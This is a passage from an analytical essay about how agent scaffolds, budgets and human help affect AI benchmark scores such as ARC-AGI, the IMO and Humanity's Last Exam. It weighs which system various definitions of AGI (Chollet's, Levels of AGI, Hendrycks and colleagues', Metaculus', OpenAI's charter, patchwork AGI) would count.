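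Evidence is mixed on whether models score lower when a scaffold differs from what they were trained on. Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks because they often couldn't call the tools in Epoch's scaffold, so a mismatch in format can lower scores. The HAL team guessed that Opus 4.5 did so well on CORE-Bench with Claude Code because Anthropic had tuned the model for it. The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped older models but hindered newer ones. Tuning a model for a scaffold can't be enough by itself to raise scores, since Opus 4.5 gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's test.

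The claim that scaffolds matter more on longer tasks has the weakest support. They might be expected to, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to forget something or go wrong. In Starace's study, the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points on the easier questions to 17 on the harder ones, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it shrank from 23 to 20. The commercial scaffolds made no clear difference on METR's tasks, some of which take people many hours. None of these studies varied the length of a task while keeping its difficulty the same.

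## How the cases compare, and which system a definition of AGI counts

The systems evaluated for the milestone claims since 2023 differ widely, and the table compares twelve of them. "Human help" means anything people contributed to the tasks or instructions beyond writing the software. A system counts as on sale only if customers could buy or switch on all of it.

| Result | Who built the scaffold | Made for this test? | Models | Budget | Human help | Hidden tasks? | Same system on sale? |
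| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra, MMLU, 90.0% | Google | Partly; tuned on MMLU questions | One | 32 samples per question | None reported | No | No |
| o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1,024 samples, about $4,560 per puzzle | None reported | Semi-private | No |
| Greenblatt with GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1, 43% | Greenblatt | Yes | One | 2,048 programs per puzzle | Handwritten examples of reasoning | Semi-private | Model only |
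| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, IMO 2024, silver level | Google DeepMind | For mathematics of this kind | Two systems | Up to three days per problem | Translation of the problems | New problems | No |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO 2025, gold level | Google DeepMind | Partly | One, in parallel | Contest time; compute undisclosed | General tips in the prompt | New problems | A faster, weaker version |
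| Grok 4 Heavy, Humanity's Last Exam, 44.4% | xAI | No | Copies of one | Undisclosed | None reported | No | Yes |
| Zoom, Humanity's Last Exam, 48.1% | Zoom | Unclear | Several companies' | Undisclosed | None reported | No | Unclear |
| NVARC, ARC-AGI-2, 24.03% | The contest team | Yes | Small ones, trained for the task | $0.20 per task | None during the run | Private | No, but the code is public |
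| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2, 54% | Poetiq | Yes | One | About $31 per puzzle | None reported | Semi-private | Model only |
| Symbolica with Claude Opus 4.6, ARC-AGI-3, 36.1% | Symbolica | Prompts yes, software no | Copies of one | $1,005 for 25 games | None reported | No | Model only |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% | ARC Prize | Yes, but minimal | One | $26,098 for 55 games | None | Semi-private | Model only |
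| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness, ARC-AGI-3, 99.9% | ARC Prize, with OpenAI's memory features | Only the link to the games | One | $18,817 for 55 games | None | Semi-private | Yes |

All twelve scores depend on people's decisions about how the model would work, such as how many answers to collect, what to keep in its memory and which answer to submit. Sometimes the model's developer made those decisions, and sometimes an outsider or the tester did. The budgets are hard to compare because some are given in samples and others in dollars or days, and Google, xAI and Zoom disclosed very little about theirs.

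The systems also received different kinds of human help. Greenblatt wrote his examples of reasoning before his system was run on the hidden puzzles, so they are part of its design, whereas the people who translated the 2024 Olympiad problems worked on the test questions themselves.

Only Astra with the Provider Adapter harness was both tested on hidden tasks and available for customers to buy in full. Grok 4 Heavy was on sale, but its test questions were public. The hidden puzzles were used to test o3-preview, which never went on sale. Astra's 99.9% is therefore the best evidence in the table of how a product performs on unseen tasks, though all of those tasks were games of one kind.

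Whether such a result counts towards AGI depends partly on what a definition includes in the system. Most people who have defined AGI say little about scaffolds, so readers have to infer from the wording whether scaffolds are included.

### Chollet's discount for knowledge and data

Chollet introduced the first ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as part of an attempt to define intelligence. He argued that skill at a known task proves little, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the system or by giving it unlimited training data. If an engineer solves an IQ-test problem and turns the solution into a program, Chollet wrote, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

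He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure is the average over many tasks, weighted by how much people value them. Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ a lot from anything the system or its developer could prepare for. Experience is the useful new information that the system receives while learning the task. Priors are the useful information that it starts with:

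priors = (H(solution) − H(solution, given the starting system)) / H(solution)

Here H is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution. If that program takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 300 when it can use the starting system, the priors are 0.7. If another system reaches the same skill at the same difficulty with priors of 0.3, and both have experience of 0.1, the denominators are 0.8 and 0.4. The second system, which started with less, therefore counts as twice as intelligent.

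This formula allows scaffolds. Chollet gives the example of an engine that looks at an ARC puzzle and writes a program to solve it. He counts the whole engine as the intelligent system and the program as its product. By that standard, Greenblatt's prompts and scripts are part of the system along with GPT-4o, but his knowledge of ARC grids adds to the priors and lowers the formula's result.

NVARC trained on a large supply of artificial puzzles, the kind of practice that Chollet wanted benchmarks to prevent, so its 24% score should be heavily discounted. The Standard harness gave Astra little help, but Astra's training also counts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games that training included. The definition gives a reason to value Astra's score more, but no practical way to calculate how much more. Chollet thought measuring prior knowledge in full was generally impractical,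 and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

The basic formula also leaves out the amount of computing a system uses, so o3-preview's 1,024 attempts per puzzle don't count against the model. Chollet listed computing as something researchers could add.

ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Applying this definition requires choosing how to measure efficiency. Astra at max effort used fewer moves than the human baseline but cost more. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, several hundred thousand times as much, but this compares a retail price, which also covers chips and staff, with the cost of energy alone.

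### Capabilities, potential and deployment

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing would be compared only with that of people fluent in English.

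Two principles in "Levels of AGI" help determine which system counts. "Capabilities, not Processes" means that a definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it. This seems to allow scaffolds, since voting among answers or calling a search engine is a way of doing a task. "Potential, not Deployment" means that a demonstration is enough, even if nobody ever deploys the system.

However, "Levels of AGI" also calls for benchmarks that approximate deployed performance. It rates OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory but possibly only "Competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts that got the best results.

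These principles conflict for o3-preview. Its 87.5% score showed potential, but customers got a model that scored 53% at medium effort. The principles agree for Astra with the Provider Adapter harness, since customers could turn on the same features. Neither score satisfies the definition, because each covers one kind of task. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), similarly criticizes existing benchmarks in general and proposes a list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

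Morris and colleagues give less credit for human help. They classify Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as "General Non-AI". A system that passes its difficult work to people therefore doesn't count as an AGI, however much it can do. Morris and colleagues don't discuss a case like the 2024 Olympiad entry, in which people did one narrow step and software did the rest.

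### Search and long context as substitutes for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about how a system gets its results. It defines an AGI as having at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Systems are scored on ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories.

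"A Definition of AGI" warns against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for another weakness. For example, a model with a very long context can keep an entire codebase in view, which hides that it won't remember any of it next week. The paper also argues that relying on long context becomes too expensive and unreliable for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Similarly, searching for documents makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts, and can also hide its lack of a lasting memory of its own experiences.

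This doesn't limit AGI to a single fixed network, because Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a separate memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. AlphaProof did something similar when it kept training during the 2024 Olympiad, although it worked only on formal proofs and would fail most of the other tests. Astra's compaction is closer to a contortion, because it puts a summary of the session back into the model's context. A score of 99.9% doesn't show that Astra would remember the game a week later.

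The definition also limits what any ARC score can prove. Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC's abstract puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth ten points out of 100. GPT-5 already had seven of those points, so a perfect ARC result could have added at most three. They add that even a system scoring 90% overall would be badly impaired if it still had no long-term memory.

Although people keep notes too, memory tests normally don't allow them, because the tests are meant to measure what the person remembers. A harder problem is who decides what the AI should do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions, points out that this one doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough. It is therefore unclear whether a model would pass if it remembers things only because its scaffold keeps prompting it to take notes.

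### "Unified" and "highly autonomous" systems

Forecasters need precise wording because someone eventually has to decide whether the event happened. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), on which more than 1,700 people have made predictions, requires a "unified" system, integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning or report on its progress. Specialised sub-systems "cobbled together" for different tests don't qualify. At least one criterion counts only a single answer, which excludes generating several and picking the best.

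This wording seems to exclude AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, because people gave the geometry to one system and the remaining problems to the other. Astra with the Provider Adapter harness looks unified, because the same model plays throughout and can report what it is doing. Zoom's combination is harder to classify. Its commercial models were general, not specialised, but nobody outside the company knows whether the combined system could explain an answer that several of them had reached by debate.

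A developer's credible statement that its system meets all the criteria can also settle the question. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" wouldn't settle it, because he didn't say that Astra met the criteria.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "systems" can cover scaffolds, tools and several models. The 2024 Olympiad entry falls short because it relied on more human help than "highly autonomous" allows, and because it did only mathematics. Astra played its games without help, but playing unfamiliar games does not amount to most economically valuable work, and its 41.4% on AutomationBench is weak evidence for a claim about work in general. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 gave AGI less weight than the charter had, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

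*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites an even wider view of intelligence, from Attard-Frost, in which agents, their environments and the people who measure them all help to produce an intelligent performance. On this view, ARC Prize's choice of harness is part of Astra's result, and no score belongs to a model alone. Attard-Frost didn't present this view as a definition of AGI, and it would be an awkward one, because changing the tester would change the system being assessed.

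### Arguments for counting only the model

The practical argument is that scores should be comparable. If one company tests its model with a code interpreter and another doesn't, their scores don't show whose model is better. ARC Prize therefore tries to give every test-taker the same procedure.

OpenAI replied in July 2026 that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation". Someone still has to choose a common harness, and it can suit one company's models better than another's, as in Princeton's web-browsing tests. A fair ranking of models therefore requires equal conditions, but they are not enough to guarantee one. Testing every model in several scaffolds would be better, though it would cost several times as much.

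Chollet argues that an engineer who writes a search program for ARC puzzles has already done some of the thinking, so it would be a mistake to credit the model with the full score.

But engineers also decide what goes into a model's training. Written-out reasoning, for example, moved from users' prompts into o1's training. If the prompt counts as the engineer's intelligence and the training counts as the model's, a company can change the verdict on its model just by moving an idea from the prompt into training. Chollet's argument rules this out, because he discounts skill gained from training data as well as skill that a developer coded by hand. His argument therefore supports discounting any preparation for a particular test, not just removing scaffolds.

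One objection to this is that training usually improves a model on many tasks at once, while a scaffold often helps with only one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that developers usually build scaffolding for a particular domain, and that it can make an agent less general elsewhere. If an engineer has to rewrite the scaffold for every new domain, the engineer is doing the adapting, and generality is mostly the ability to adapt. This objection seems right, but it applies far more to Greenblatt's ARC prompts than to a memory feature that works the same way for every task.

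### Arguments for counting the whole system

No model runs without a scaffold, and even the Standard harness is one. A score for "the model alone" is therefore a score for the model in somebody's minimal scaffold. Scaffolds are not all equivalent, so readers need to know which one was used.

People also use tools. An accountant is worse at accounting without a spreadsheet, but we still attribute the skill to the accountant. Morris and colleagues left open whether people should have tools when their performance is measured for the human baseline, and thought the answer might depend on the task. For instance, they would judge a self-driving car's safety by comparing it with a driver who has ordinary modern safety aids.

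The usual reply is that people choose their own tools and work out how to use them, whereas developers give models both the tools and the instructions. Models have started to do more of this themselves. In ARC Prize's test with the PRO-LONG scaffold, Astra wrote its own tools for each game and built small software libraries for some longer runs. It seems fair to credit a model with tools it makes, but less so with the search algorithms that Schema's developers supplied.

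Even self-made tools complicate a comparison with people, however. For a fair baseline, ARC Prize would have to test some programmers with laptops.

The remaining argument is that AI affects the world through the systems people use. An employer deciding whether to automate a job cares about the product, including its search tool and memory. Someone worried about misuse should assume attackers will build the best scaffold they can. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the minimal harness and 96.7% in Schema, so a score from a minimal scaffold can be a poor guide to what a model will do later.

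A score from a heavy scaffold can mislead too. Few people would have paid $4,560 a puzzle to use o3-preview, even if OpenAI had sold it. Scaffolds also change faster than models, so results for a whole product go out of date sooner than results for the model alone. The argument is good, but it supports testing with the scaffold and budget that people are likely to use, which may not produce the highest score.

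For a claim about AGI, the case for counting the whole system seems stronger. Most of the definitions concern what a system can do, and none clearly restricts the system to one set of weights. But counting the whole system is reasonable only if the developers stop adapting it before the test begins.

### Freezing the system before the test

Chollet described a property that suggests how to arrange this. "Developer-aware generalization" is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Ordinary machine-learning tests check only that the data are new to the system, and ignore whatever the developer built in. A test of the stricter property could work like this:

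1. Developers build any system they like, with any number of models, prompts and tools.
2. They hand over a complete copy, and the tester sets a budget.
3. The tester picks tasks that the developers haven't seen, including some of a kind they haven't seen.
4. The system works alone. It may take notes, write tools or even retrain itself, but no person may change it or help it.
5. The tester publishes the score, the cost and a full record of the run.

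The freeze stops people from changing the system, but the system may still change itself. If the weights had to stay fixed, the test would rule out the training that AlphaProof and NVARC's system did during their runs, as well as the continual learning that Hendrycks and colleagues consider essential. Chollet also tests a fixed program in his formal model, but he calls this a conceptual device and says that in real life the whole system keeps adapting.

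The Kaggle contests come closest to this arrangement, and First Proof's test on research problems was similar. The 2024 Olympiad entry wouldn't qualify, because people translated the problems after seeing them. Scores on public tasks, such as Symbolica's and Zoom's, don't qualify either. Astra's result comes fairly close, but OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so ARC Prize has to trust that the company doesn't change anything or keep the tasks.

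The contests also show the main weakness of freezing. It stops developers from tuning a system to the tasks but not to the type of task, so even Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is weak evidence of general ability. Chollet made the same objection in 2019 to benchmarks that test game-playing systems on new levels of a familiar game. ARC Prize's check on outside systems, which compares their public and hidden scores, can't catch this problem, because both sets have the same format. (The check is also fairly loose for ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 15 points.)

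The unfamiliar kinds of task in step 3 therefore matter most. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to testing existing models on such tasks, and every leading model scored below 1%, though the harness may have understated their abilities. Astra came out more than five months later, when OpenAI knew the format well. A stricter test would be to save the September version of Astra, with its memory features, and run it on the next ARC-AGI benchmark the day that benchmark is released.

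New kinds of task may need a new interface. NVARC's system, for example, returns grids and has no way to press a key. If its developers wrote an adapter after the freeze, they would be helping the system, and if the tester wrote it, the score would depend partly on the tester's work. The simplest solution is to agree in advance on a general interface, such as a screen, keyboard and mouse. This would exclude most contest entries, which seems acceptable in a test of general intelligence.

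Even with a frozen system and new tasks, nobody can fully check whether the model's training data contained something similar, and each set of tasks loses its value once developers have seen it. The system's score also doesn't show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. It shows only that the combination can handle tasks its developers didn't prepare it for. That is probably enough to support a claim about AGI, but not a claim that one company's model is better than another's.

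### AGI as a network of models

Freezing a system requires it to have a clear boundary. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear in a system without one. In their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", many agents that aren't AGI individually pass work to one another and together match a person's generality.

Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. They expect costs to push AI towards networks like this, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks and a top general model would be wasteful. Such a network might improve gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning the work.

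The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that including them arguably makes the idea trivial, since AI with enough human help can already do almost anything. But they would still count a network as AGI, "in a weaker sense", if it set its own goals and used people only for narrow or physical jobs. Translating Olympiad problems is fairly narrow work, but Google's staff rather than AlphaProof arranged it.

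They suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by its results. It should routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general. A benchmark could test this, but an average score isn't enough. Suppose two models each solve 45 out of 100 questions, and 30 of these are the same, so together they solve 60. A program that always picked the right model's answer would score 60%, 15 points above either model, without solving any question that both had failed. Zoom's 2.3-point lead could easily have arisen this way.

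The tester would therefore need results for each question from the network and from every member alone, with each member given the same budget as the network. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so "can't solve alone" means little without a limit on attempts. ProofCouncil beat Astra by two problems in First Proof's test but spent about 52 times as much, and nobody knows how many problems Astra would have solved with the same money.

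Breadth is harder to show, because a network could do well on the closed questions of Humanity's Last Exam without being able to plan a project or learn a new skill. A set of tests like that of Hendrycks and colleagues would be more informative, but a network that passed would still meet only some definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues' focus on capabilities is a reason to count it, while under Metaculus's criteria it might be excluded as a collection of specialists.

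A benchmark also needs a fixed set of agents to test, but Tomašev and colleagues focus mainly on open markets where agents come and go. They recommend continuously monitoring three things in these markets: the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. Benchmarks could help measure the first, but the other two require data on how agents interact.

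The benchmark results so far give the hypothesis little support. Newer models soon overtook Zoom's combination and Poetiq's loop, though this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because both systems were small and neither was an open network. Falling prices may be a bigger problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model, beat Poetiq's specialised system on ARC-AGI-2 at a tiny fraction of the cost. Tomašev and colleagues expected general models to get cheaper and replied that specialists might still cost slightly less, but a slight saving is a much weaker reason to build a network than a large one.
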